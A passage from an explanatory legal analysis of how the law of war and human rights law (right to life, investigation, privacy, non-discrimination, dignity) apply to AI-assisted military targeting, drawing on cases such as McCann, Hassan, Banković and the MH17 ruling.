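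Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. If each decision needed 50 megabytes, the records for the 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the Iran war would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Full video would need more. Records are harder to keep for weapons that destroy themselves, because their sensor data may be lost in the explosion. The force using them should record the permitted targets, area and time limit before launch, and save whatever the weapon transmits during flight.

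Even complete logs have limits, since a recorded time doesn't prove that the operator thought about the decision. An enemy could also use the records to learn how to fool the software. That is a good reason to restrict access, but the people who ordered or approved a strike shouldn't control the only copy. The force could send a sealed copy to an inspector general or another independent body immediately after the strike. The Senate's proposed repository of failures could then draw on these records.

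Suppliers often can't provide the missing records. For example, the government version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

Courts could give states a reason to keep good records by treating a missing log as evidence against them. The International Court of Justice did something similar in 1949, when it considered a British claim over mines that had damaged two warships in Albanian waters. Britain couldn't easily obtain direct proof from territory that Albania controlled, so the court allowed it to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. An armed force has even tighter control over its own targeting software, and a victim's family shouldn't lose its case because the force failed to record what the operator saw.

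## When human rights law applies to military operations

A family that can't sue over a mistaken strike may still have a claim under human rights law, which gives individuals rights as well as imposing duties on states. A human rights court can order a state to pay compensation even if the state's own judges refused to hear the case. But the family must first show that human rights law still applies in war and binds a state acting outside its own territory. International courts have consistently accepted the first point but struggled with the second, which matters a great deal for AI-assisted strikes because the operator and the target are often in different countries.

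### Does human rights law continue in war?

Two treaties are especially important. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, forbids "arbitrary" killing. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine, and bound Russia until 16 September 2022.

The leading statement on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in wartime is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Some states had argued that using nuclear weapons would violate the right to life. The court replied that the Covenant still applies in wartime and that no state may suspend its protection of life. But the Covenant forbids only arbitrary killing, and in hostilities the law of armed conflict determines which killings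 are arbitrary. The court called that law the *lex specialis*, the more specific rule, which takes priority over a general one.

Under this approach, a gun crew that kills a sleeping enemy soldier doesn't violate the Covenant, because the law of war permits the attack. A crew that shells a house without taking feasible steps to check who is inside breaks the law of war, so any resulting deaths are also arbitrary under the Covenant.

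The court later moved away from giving one body of law priority. In 2004 it rejected Israel's argument that its human rights treaties did not apply in occupied Palestinian territory. It said that some rights fall only under the law of war, some only under human rights law, and some under both, but it did not say which rights belonged in which group. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, it repeated this explanation without the term *lex specialis* and said that both bodies of law had to be considered. In 2024, in another opinion on the Palestinian territory, it confirmed that human rights treaties continue to apply in armed conflict and occupation.

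In *Right to Life in Armed Conflict*, Schabas criticises the 1996 approach and asks whether a killing that the law of war permits can still violate human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, thinks it can in at least one situation. In its General Comment 36 (2018), it considers that a state automatically violates the right to life if its war of aggression causes deaths. Otherwise, it accepts that lethal force consistent with the law of war is generally not arbitrary.

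For most strikes, human rights law matters in practice mainly because it gives victims a right, and sometimes a court in which to enforce it. It usually doesn't set a stricter rule about whom the operator may attack.

### Derogation and the Hassan case

States can suspend, or "derogate from", some human rights obligations in an emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention permits this in war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must notify the Council of Europe and explain its reasons. It can't suspend the ban on torture, and it can depart from the right to life only for deaths "resulting from lawful acts of war". The Covenant has a similar procedure but allows no derogation from the right to life.

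Derogation is particularly important under the European Convention because Article 2, which protects the right to life, lists the purposes for which a state may use lethal force instead of prohibiting "arbitrary" killing. The force must be absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. A planned attack on an enemy barracks fits none of these purposes, so a state would seem to need a derogation to fight a war lawfully under the Convention.

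When the European Court of Human Rights examined the question in 2014, no state had ever derogated from its human rights obligations for a military mission abroad. It's unclear whether a state could, since its government would find it hard to show that a distant intervention involved a threat to the life of its own nation.

The 2014 case was the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hassan v. the United Kingdom*. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, British troops found Tarek Hassan on the roof of his brother's house with an AK-47. They held him at a camp as a suspected combatant, decided after two interviews that he was a harmless civilian, and released him about nine days after his capture. The European Convention on Human Rights lists the permitted reasons for detention, and Britain had not derogated from it. The list doesn't include holding someone as a security risk without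 planning to charge them, but the Geneva Conventions permit this in an international armed conflict.

The British government argued that the law of war displaced the Convention's rule. Hassan's brother replied that the treaty's drafters had thought about war, with the memory of one still fresh, and had decided that states must derogate openly if they wanted more freedom. The judges took a middle position. The Convention continued to apply, but they interpreted its detention rule to accommodate the powers that the Geneva Conventions give to states. They set several conditions:

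- The conflict must be an international one.
- The detention must comply with the law of war and must not be arbitrary.
- An impartial body must review it soon after it begins, and frequently after that.
- The state must specifically ask the court to take the law of war into account.

The court found no violation by 13 votes to four. The result is sensible, because a treaty that made every prisoner-of-war camp illegal would be widely ignored. But it also gives governments much less reason to derogate, which requires public notice, so a government can now wait until it is sued to say which rules it believed it was following.

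### When a lawful attack might still violate the Convention

*Hassan* concerned detention, and the European Court of Human Rights has not settled whether the same reasoning applies to killing. The court could have decided this in July 2025, in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, but the facts did not require it to.

Part of the case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile, fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists, destroyed the airliner and killed all 298 people on board. The missile crew had the launch vehicle but not the rest of the Buk system, which includes a separate radar for finding targets. According to Dutch evidence that Russia did not contest, the vehicle's own radar could identify only friendly military aircraft and labelled everything else, including airliners, a "foe".

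The judges accepted that the crew had probably mistaken the plane for a military aircraft. They first asked whether the attack complied with the law of war. Russia had supplied no information about how the crew chose or checked the target, so the court inferred that nobody had taken other steps to identify the plane. Firing without those steps broke the rules on distinction and precautions. Because the attack broke the law of war, it could not be a lawful act of war under the Convention, and Russia had violated the passengers' right to life.

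The operator sincerely believed the label "foe", but that did not protect the state, because nobody had compensated for the radar's known weakness. The launcher had no AI, but the same reasoning would apply to targeting software that can't tell civilians from soldiers.

The court did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction, or how to treat an attack that complies with the law of war when the state has not derogated from the Convention. The judges acknowledged that the law of war and the Convention might conflict in the second case. They also said that the law of war never excludes the Convention completely, and described the law of war as an aid to interpretation. This suggests that they would try to reconcile the two, as in *Hassan*, but they have not yet done so for a killing that was lawful under the law of war.

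### Control of territory and control over a person

Whether human rights law applies to a state's actions abroad depends on jurisdiction. Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect the rights of everyone "within their jurisdiction". Even when a soldier's conduct counts as the state's, a claim under the Convention fails unless the victim was also within that state's jurisdiction.

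Jurisdiction is mainly territorial, and the European Court recognises two main exceptions.

*Effective control of an area* exists when a state's armed forces, or a local administration that depends on them, hold foreign territory. The court looks mainly at the strength of the military presence. A state with such control must secure the full range of Convention rights there, as Turkey must in northern Cyprus.

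A state has *control over a person* when its agents have that person in their physical power, most obviously in custody. British troops had this control over Hassan from the moment they captured him, even though the invasion was still going on. The state then owes the person only the rights relevant to their situation. For example, it must not torture a prisoner, but it needn't provide schools for the prisoner's town.

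A remote strike fits neither exception well, because the operator's state may have no troops within hundreds of kilometres of the target and has not detained that person. The operator's only control over the target is the ability to kill. If that were enough for jurisdiction, the requirement would exclude almost no one a state harmed. If it isn't enough, a drone crew that kills a man from the air might not violate his rights under the Convention, even though soldiers who captured and shot him would.

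The court has held that a decision taken inside a country does not create jurisdiction merely because it affects people abroad, so the victim of a strike abroad cannot establish jurisdiction just by showing that the operator or the software was in the attacking country. But in a 2023 case about British interception of communications, the court found that Britain had jurisdiction over the interference with privacy because it took place in Britain, although the people affected lived elsewhere. A person abroad might therefore be able to complain about an intelligence agency that collected their messages in Britain to train targeting software, but not about the strike that the software recommended.

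### Four cases on force abroad

The court's first major ruling on air strikes was *Banković*, in 2001. NATO aircraft had bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade in 1999, killing 16 people. Relatives and a survivor argued that the attack brought the victims within the jurisdiction of the NATO states that belonged to the Convention. The judges refused to accept that anyone "adversely affected by an act" of a state, anywhere in the world, was within its jurisdiction. They also thought that a state's duties under Article 1 could not be "divided and tailored" to fit the circumstances, so a broad reading of jurisdiction could have given the victims of a single bomb every right in the treaty. They dismissed the case without considering whether the attack was lawful.

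*Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died during British security operations in Basra in 2003. The European Court of Human Rights held that they were within British jurisdiction because Britain was an occupying power and had taken over some of the work of a government, including keeping order. This was so whether or not Britain had effective control of the whole area. One of the six was a woman who died in an exchange of fire, and nobody knew which side had fired the fatal bullet. She was still within British jurisdiction because a British patrol had taken part.

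The judges also accepted that rights could be "divided and tailored" after all, and that jurisdiction could arise outside Europe. Three years later they applied similar reasoning to the Netherlands, which was not an occupying power, after troops under Dutch command shot a man at a checkpoint in Iraq. Neither ruling settled whether human rights law applied when a state bombed a place where it had no role in keeping order.

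In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, decided in January 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia did not have jurisdiction over the people its bombs and shells hit during the five days of fighting with Georgia in August 2008. The judges reasoned that armies fighting for an area "in a context of chaos" don't control it, and they found that Russia didn't control the people it hit either. Earlier cases had accepted jurisdiction over some shootings of people who hadn't been arrested, such as when Turkish or Turkish Cypriot forces fired into a crowd at close range. The judges distinguished those cases as "isolated and specific acts involving an element of proximity".

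The European Court of Human Rights decided this point by 11 votes to six, according to its press release *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict* (2021). The majority also mentioned the large number of alleged victims, the difficulty of establishing the facts, and the fact that other law mainly governed the fighting. *The 2021 ECtHR decision in Georgia v Russia (II)* criticises the court for relying on considerations outside the law instead of a sound reading of "jurisdiction". That criticism is persuasive, because a large volume of evidence may make a case hard to judge but has no bearing on whether a state had power over the people it bombed. The ruling also gave civilians the least protection during the fighting, when they were in the most danger.

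In the 2025 judgment, the court reached the opposite result for Russia's attacks on Ukraine between 2014 and September 2022. It found that the attacks were extensive and strategically planned, and that Russia carried them out to take authority over Ukrainian territory and people. Such planning was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". By attacking for that purpose, Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected, even in places it never held.

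Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the court, calls the judgment a watershed for the Convention's reach over hostilities, and JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) considers its ruling on jurisdiction the most consequential innovation. The ruling is a large step, but its reach may be limited. The judges tied the new finding to a campaign to seize territory, stressed that the invasion was an unprecedented attack on the values of the Council of Europe, and did not say that the 2021 decision was wrong. A state that bombs another country's missile factories without seeking territory could therefore argue that *Banković* still protects it.

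The contrast between the two wars is also weaker than the court suggests. The court acknowledged in its 2021 judgment that Russia was trying to take control of parts of Georgia in 2008, and a report quoted in that judgment describes the Russian operations as "well-planned and well-executed". The clearest differences are that the attacks on Ukraine lasted for years and Russia's aims there were much larger. Neither difference gives an armed force a rule it can apply to a single strike, and a later court could narrow or extend the 2025 ruling.

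### The UN committee's test and the American objection

The UN Human Rights Committee uses a broader test for the Covenant. A state must respect the right to life of everyone "over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control". This includes people outside any territory it holds if its military activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) points out that the Committee's test is power over a person's enjoyment of the right, rather than the usual test of power over the person.

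The Committee's test easily covers a remote strike, because a drone crew has power over whether its target lives, even though it has none over where he goes or what he says. The test could also cover a bystander whom the software misidentifies as a fighter, since a known error rate makes such deaths reasonably foreseeable.

This interpretation comes close to the idea, rejected by the European Court of Human Rights in *Banković*, that a state has jurisdiction over anyone it harms. The words "direct and reasonably foreseeable" limit it somewhat, and would probably exclude a person who died years later because a war had damaged the economy. The Committee's interpretations don't bind states, although the International Court of Justice has said it gives them great weight.

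The United States rejects the Committee's approach. Article 2 of the Covenant protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and since 1995 the government has maintained that a person must meet both conditions. On that reading, the Covenant doesn't apply to an American strike in another country, or even to an American prison there. The government also regards the law of war as the controlling law for the conduct of hostilities.

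The American reading has support in the treaty's history as well as its wording. In 1950 the American delegate, Eleanor Roosevelt, sought the reference to territory because her government did not want to guarantee Covenant rights in the countries it was occupying after the Second World War. But in 2004 the International Court of Justice concluded from the drafting records that the drafters had not meant to let states escape their obligations when they exercised jurisdiction abroad. In 1981 the Committee had already found Uruguay responsible for the treatment of people its agents seized in neighbouring countries, reasoning that a state should not be free to commit abuses abroad that are forbidden at home. Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, advised in 2010 that the American position was no longer tenable, but the government kept it.

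The better view is that the Covenant applies abroad at least where a state holds territory or prisoners, because the International Court of Justice and the Committee agree. The argument that it also applies to a remote strike relies much more on the Committee's view. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), a statement for UN talks in Geneva, asserts that human rights law applies to military AI in peace and war, throughout a system's life. It is right about war, but it does not address the harder question of which people abroad can rely on that law.

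### One system, four uses

Suppose a state uses software that combines phone records, camera images and data on people's movements to flag people who may be making bombs. An operator reviews each result and recommends what to do. The software flags a similar man in each of four places.

| Use | Which law governs? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Policing at home | Human rights law | Very sure, if there is no armed conflict |
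| Detention in occupied territory | Both bodies of law | Fairly sure; the United States and Israel dispute that the Covenant applies |
| Drone strike outside any battlefield | Human rights law, if the man is within the state's jurisdiction | Unsure; the Committee says he is, the United States says he isn't, and the European Court has not settled it |
| Strike in active hostilities | The law of war, and possibly human rights law | Very sure about the law of war, but unsure about human rights law |

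When the man is in the state's own territory, its jurisdiction is rarely in doubt. The police may kill him only if this is absolutely necessary, for example because he is about to set off a bomb. A high score doesn't show that killing him is necessary. The same rule applies if soldiers carry out the operation instead of police officers. If the violence grew into a civil war, the law of war would apply too.

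Soldiers in occupied territory detain the man because of his score. They physically control him, and their army may also control the area. A European state could rely on *Hassan* to hold him as a security risk without charge if the Geneva Conventions allow it and an impartial body reviews the case promptly. *Hassan* covers only international conflicts, so the state could not use it to hold a suspect in a civil war.

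The hardest case is a drone strike that kills a man in a country where there is no fighting. Without an armed conflict, the law of war doesn't apply, and human rights law would almost never permit a planned killing. The attacking state may argue that it is in an armed conflict with the man's organisation and that the conflict extends to wherever he goes. The United States has argued this about al-Qaeda, but many lawyers reject it.

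The European Court could decide the drone case either way. *Banković* weighs against the claim by the man's family, because the court later described it as excluding jurisdiction over a single, instantaneous act abroad. But in *Carter*, a 2021 case about the poisoning of the Russian defector Alexander Litvinenko in London, the court found that Russia had jurisdiction because its agents had physical power over his life "in a situation of proximate targeting". A crew that follows one named man for hours before firing has more in common with those poisoners than with the pilots who bombed a television station in *Banković*. But the poisoners met their victim in person, and the court might require that. If there is no armed conflict and the American reading of the Covenant is correct, neither the law of war nor that treaty protects the man, which would leave him with less treaty protection than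 an enemy soldier in battle.

If a state strikes a man in a town it is trying to capture during active hostilities, the law of war certainly governs the strike. Since July 2025, the European Convention on Human Rights probably does too, if the state is a party to it and the strike is part of a planned campaign to take territory. It is much less certain that the Convention applies if the state only wants to destroy weapons from the air.

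The Minab school strike shows how much victims' legal options depend on who carried out the attack. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the European Court can't hear the families' case. All three have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's test, the children were within American jurisdiction, because firing a missile at a building based on a label ten years out of date directly and foreseeably affects the people inside. But the United States denies that the Covenant applies, and it has never accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. The Committee can question American officials about the strike when it next reviews the country's record, but it can't order them to answer.

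## What human rights law requires of military AI

When human rights law protects someone from a military AI system, it governs the attack itself, how commanders plan the operation, how analysts collect the data, and how the state investigates a death. Most of the leading cases concern soldiers and police officers who did not use AI, but the same duties apply to those who do.

### Planning to avoid killing

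The right to life limits force most strictly outside hostilities. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, 2025) takes three conditions from UN standards for police: force must be necessary, it must be proportionate to the threat, and officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Proportionality in this setting also takes account of the target's life, unlike in the law of war.

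A software flag identifying a man as a bomb-maker doesn't show whether he is about to hurt someone or whether he can be arrested. Outside hostilities, the software should display evidence of identity separately from evidence of an immediate threat, and show the officer the options short of killing.

The leading European case on planning is *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, British special forces shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had left a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The car contained no bomb, and none of the three had a weapon or a detonator.

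The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives, so their own actions didn't violate the right to life. But by ten votes to nine, the judges held that Britain had violated it in how the authorities controlled the operation. Officials had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong, and the soldiers they sent had been trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

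The judges in *McCann* said the soldiers had been told a series of working hypotheses as if they were certainties, which made the shooting almost unavoidable. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a car contains a bomb, 80% sure that the bomb has a remote trigger and 80% sure that a particular man has the trigger. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. If an AI tool displays only "bomber", the soldier can't see that uncertainty. *McCann* therefore supports a firm design requirement that whoever decides to fire must see the uncertainty along with the recommendation.

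The planning duty also covers military operations. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the court considered an attack in which Russian aircraft dropped large bombs on rebels in Katyr-Yurt, a Chechen village full of displaced civilians. Russia had not derogated from the Convention, so the court applied the ordinary standard and found that the commanders had not planned the operation with the necessary care for civilians.

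Human Rights Watch doubts that an autonomous weapon could ever meet the three police conditions, because it might misread a face or a tone of voice, frightened people might behave oddly in front of it, and it couldn't talk someone into surrendering. These are good reasons for caution, but they are partly forecasts about fast-changing technology. A more lasting objection is that force can stop being necessary in a second, for example when a suspect drops his weapon. A machine that fires whenever someone matches a profile would still fire unless its designers had planned for that change.

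### Paragraph 65 of General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed autonomous weapons in paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life. It said that states that develop, buy, sell or use weapons must always consider the effect on that right, and gave the example of autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". In the Committee's view, states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

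This is a conditional ban that puts the burden on the state that wants the weapon. But the Committee didn't say who has to be satisfied or what evidence would be enough, so a government could hold a secret review and declare that it had met the condition. The Committee was firmer about protests, saying in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

Paragraph 65 also covers "means or methods of warfare", so lawyers can dispute whether it applies to software that only advises, as they do with Article 36 reviews. Paragraph 64 may be more useful for such software, because there the Committee says that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify targets. For a tool that ranks buildings, this could mean publishing which kinds of evidence it uses and what a person must check, without revealing the exact settings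 to the enemy.

### Investigating a death

A state must also investigate when its forces may have killed someone unlawfully. Under the European Convention, investigators must be independent of the people they are investigating. They must act promptly, without waiting for a complaint, and secure the evidence. The investigation must be capable of establishing whether the force was justified and who was responsible, but it need not end in a conviction. The family must be able to take part as far as its interests require, and the public must be able to see enough to hold the authorities to account.

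War makes this harder, and the court allows for that only up to a point. *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) concerned a man shot by troops under Dutch command at an Iraqi checkpoint. The court found a violation because Dutch military investigators had withheld important documents from the Dutch judges who reviewed the case, including a list of the Iraqi personnel who had fired. The investigators had also waited hours to question the officer who fired, which left him free to compare accounts with witnesses. The metal fragments taken from the body were later lost.

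*Hanan v. Germany* (2021) shows how much a good record can help. On 4 September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen and that were stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz, Afghanistan. People had gathered around the tankers, and the bombs killed many civilians, including Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged 12 and 8. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that only insurgents were present, and an informant had repeatedly assured him of this.

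The European Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate even though the deaths occurred abroad during hostilities, and found unanimously that Germany had fulfilled it. Klein's own unit carried out the first inspection of the site, so that inspection lacked independence. But the main issue was what Klein had known, and prosecutors had recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots and the aircraft's thermal images. Hanan had complained only about the investigation, so the Court did not rule on whether the strike itself was lawful.

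If software had classified everyone around the tankers as an insurgent, prosecutors would also have needed a log of what it showed Klein. They could have used the log to judge whether he had good reason to trust the system, even if it was opaque. Without it, they might have had little more than his own account. A force that chooses not to log recommendations risks violating the duty to investigate, even if the strike was lawful.

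The investigation into the Minab school strike would probably not meet the European standard. The investigators reported to the command that carried out the strike, and the Pentagon had not released their findings seven months later.

### What a remedy requires

The Covenant also entitles victims to an effective remedy, which can include compensation, an acknowledgement of the wrong and guarantees that it won't happen again. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would deny people this right, because nobody could fairly convict an operator for a machine's unpredictable act.

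*McCann* suggests that this argument goes too far, because the court held Britain responsible even though the soldiers were not at fault. The remedy may still be limited. The judges awarded the relatives only legal costs because the three people killed had been planning a bombing. Human Rights Watch's argument is stronger where the law requires a prosecution, as it does for deliberate unlawful killings.

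Opacity also weakens the promise not to repeat the harm. An armed force that can't find out why its software mistook a clinic for a command post can't credibly say it has fixed the fault. It should stop using the tool for that purpose until tests show that the fault is gone.

### Privacy and the data behind a target list

Targeting software is likely to affect the right to privacy first, often years before a strike. The Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, so a state needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim for collecting personal data. The collection must also be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, and the state should use the least intrusive method that works.

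Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) report in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that delegates at a UN meeting on military AI in June 2026 mostly treated data as a neutral technical input. But the data can include face scans, movements and messages obtained through mass surveillance. Joris and colleagues argue that collecting such data needs its own legal basis, whether or not anyone later uses the AI system in a war.

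In practice, a headquarters would have to justify each dataset separately. If it wanted the phone records of all two million people in a region to find 500 fighters, it would be searching the records of 4,000 people for every fighter. If records from the areas around known rocket launches were enough to find the same fighters, and covered 20,000 people, that figure would fall to 40. It would be very hard to justify the larger search as necessary.

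Human Rights Watch takes the stricter view that mass surveillance for autonomous weapons would always fail the test. The European Court of Human Rights hasn't gone that far. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk for national security, but it required safeguards at every stage, including independent authorisation at the start, and found that the British system of the time fell short. Human Rights Watch also argues that building these weapons may not be a legitimate aim, but this argument assumes that the weapons violate other rights, which is disputed.

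Reuse of data is a more serious weakness in current practice. People may give their fingerprints to get food aid or pass a checkpoint, and an intelligence agency may later use the prints to compile a target list. People who suspect this may avoid seeking aid. Designers can reduce the danger by labeling every record with its source and permitted purpose, and by making the software reject records obtained for other purposes.

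### Error rates that differ between groups

Human rights law forbids discrimination even in an emergency, and the law of war has a similar rule against "adverse distinction". A tool's overall error rate can hide a violation. Suppose a city has 90,000 civilians from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority, and a tool wrongly flags 1% of the majority and 5% of the minority. It makes 1,400 mistakes, an overall error rate of 1.4%, but a civilian from the minority is five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

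The best-known real figures come from a 2018 study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Human Rights Watch reports that the error rate was never above 0.8% for light-skinned men, but was more than 20% for darker-skinned women in one system and more than 34% in the other two. The study is old and didn't test weapons, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of current targeting software, but it shows why testers need to report results for each group.

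Disability raises problems that more data may not solve. Human Rights Watch describes a test in which a model predicted that a wheelchair user would move forwards when the person was moving backwards. Extra training data only increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. Software could also mistake a walking stick for a rifle. Young men risk being misidentified as fighters because records of past fighters are mostly of men. In Gaza, the officer who checked only that each Lavender target was male relied on the same generalisation.

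If testers find a difference, they could raise the cut-off score for the minority until the tool wrongly flags only 1% of them, which would reduce the mistakes from 500 to 100. But the tool would miss more real fighters in the group, and using a different cut-off for each ethnic group may itself be discriminatory. Collecting more data about the minority might improve accuracy, but would also increase surveillance of people whom the state may already watch too closely. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this conflict between equality and privacy. The safest course is often to stop using the score for that group and rely on evidence about the individual.

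The public sector equality duty in British law can require public bodies to check AI tools for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the police. However, the UK Supreme Court decided in 2023 that the duty doesn't extend to people living outside the United Kingdom, so it would not protect the residents of a foreign city from a biased targeting tool.

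### Can a machine respect the person it kills?

Dignity means that every person has a worth that others must respect. Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon would violate dignity even if it never made a mistake, because a machine can't understand the value of a life or feel reluctant to end one, and it reduces its target to data points. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that a human being has to make the decision to kill and bear the burden of it.

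The obvious reply is that war already kills people this way. A gunner who shells a map reference never sees the people there, and they may die without anyone having thought about them as individuals. It's hard to see how the victim of a human-aimed bomb is treated with more respect than the victim of an autonomous drone. Humans, unlike machines, also kill out of hatred or for revenge.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner, or the officer who gave the order, at least judged that particular attack and can be asked to justify it. The commander who launches an autonomous weapon also makes a judgment, though perhaps not about the particular person attacked. That is a real loss, but it also occurs when an operator approves a name after 20 seconds, so the argument can't be confined to autonomous weapons.

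In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that this would violate the innocent passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects, even though humans would have ordered the attack. They objected to the reason for killing the passengers, so their objection would have been the same if a computer had fired the missile.

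The dignity argument is strongest against weapons that seek out and attack people who match a profile, because nobody considers whether the person is trying to surrender or has a reason to be there. It is weaker as a general legal rule. Human Rights Watch concedes that the right to life does not itself require compassion, and no international court has applied the argument to an autonomous weapon.

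### Who accepts these duties

The UN Human Rights Council (2022) asked its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, to study new military technologies. A draft of the study found that no international standards specified what existing human rights law required in this field, according to Raja (2025), in *HRC's "think tank" holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February*. The final version, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee, 2025), applies human rights law to the whole life of a system, from design to use. It also records a dispute over the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule exists. Some states and campaigners think the clause supports a ban on autonomous weapons, while others think it supports only regulation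 or doubt that it has much legal force.

India rejects this approach. Its delegate told the council in September 2025 that humanitarian law, "not human rights law", governs these technologies in the military domain (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025)). He argued that humanitarian law balances humanity against military necessity, and that the weapons convention is the better place for the discussion. India has a point about expertise, and about attacks in active hostilities, where humanitarian law supplies most of the rules. But its position is hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's repeated rulings that human rights law continues to apply in war. India also doesn't explain which law would govern data that an army collects in peacetime.

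Campaigners disagree about how far to restrict military AI. Privacy International, in its submission to the June 2026 meeting, called for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. It also wants companies to state which personal data they process for military customers, on what legal basis and under whose oversight. *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (Association for Progressive Communications), from the same week, goes further and calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the steps that lead to a strike. Its signatories believe that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm.

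Human rights law doesn't clearly require a moratorium. The closest it comes is the condition in paragraph 65, which applies to a system that nobody has shown to be lawful. A moratorium would prevent mistakes by bad tools, but depending on its wording, it could also stop a headquarters from using software that warns of civilians near a target.

Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights, took a more moderate position in *AI in conflict* (2026), published on 13 November. He accepted that responsible use of AI could help to protect civilians and reduce military casualties, but warned that these systems are often opaque and unpredictable and may rely on outdated or biased data. Ancsy (2026) reports in *Európa Tanács* that he sees the question now as whether people have meaningful oversight of military AI, rather than whether armed forces should use it. He urged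 governments to write meaningful human control into law at that month's talks in Geneva. His statement isn't binding on any government, though it carries moral weight.

### The defence exclusions

Europe has two major laws on AI, and neither covers a purely military targeting system. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Because the exclusion is limited to these purposes, the Act does apply if an army lends its software to the police to search for a bomb-maker within the country.

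The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence". This follows the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which keeps defence out of its work. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. The Framework Convention therefore doesn't cover a military targeting system, but the European Court of Human Rights can hear a claim from the family of someone killed with the help of such a system, if the victim was within the state's jurisdiction.

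Joris and colleagues want rules on military AI to build on both bodies of law. They also cite a 2024 General Assembly resolution that calls on states not to use AI that can't comply with human rights law. That resolution is expressly limited to the non-military domain, so it doesn't show that states have already accepted this requirement for their armed forces. The proposal is still reasonable for future rules, since the same companies often sell the same models to civilian and military customers.

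The law of war, human rights treaties and national constitutions still apply without any special AI statute. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the armed forces set aside many of its rules when defence requires it, but they still need a lawful basis for using personal data. The exclusions mostly remove regulatory safeguards, such as compulsory risk assessments, technical documentation and a regulator that can inspect a system before it harms anyone. Enforcing the remaining law depends much more on victims being able to find out what happened and bring a case.

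### Britain's human-centricity assessment

The UK Ministry of Defence's human-centricity assessment could fill part of this gap because teams carry it out before fielding a system. *What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity*, a training card made with the ministry's research laboratory, explains how to do the assessment. The card is a guide for discussion and doesn't replace the formal procedure in JSP 936.

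| Duty | What the card covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit killing | Necessity, proportionality, telling lawful targets from others, and how options reach the operator | The stricter rule outside hostilities, and planning for wrong intelligence |
| Investigate and provide a remedy | A general call for accountability | Evidence, independent investigators and compensation |
| Protect privacy | Data protection rules and advice to consult a specialist | The legal basis for data that feeds a target list |
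| Avoid discrimination | Unequal effects of displacement, food shortages and environmental damage | Error rates for each group |
| Respect dignity | A statement that dignity is crucial | Any way to test for it |

Some of the omissions matter less than they seem to, because the ministry has separate principles on responsibility and bias. The card is also broader than human rights law in places. For example, it directs teams to consider whether long-term use of a system could make operators more likely to be violent at home. That risk is worth studying, though a court is unlikely to order an army to do so.

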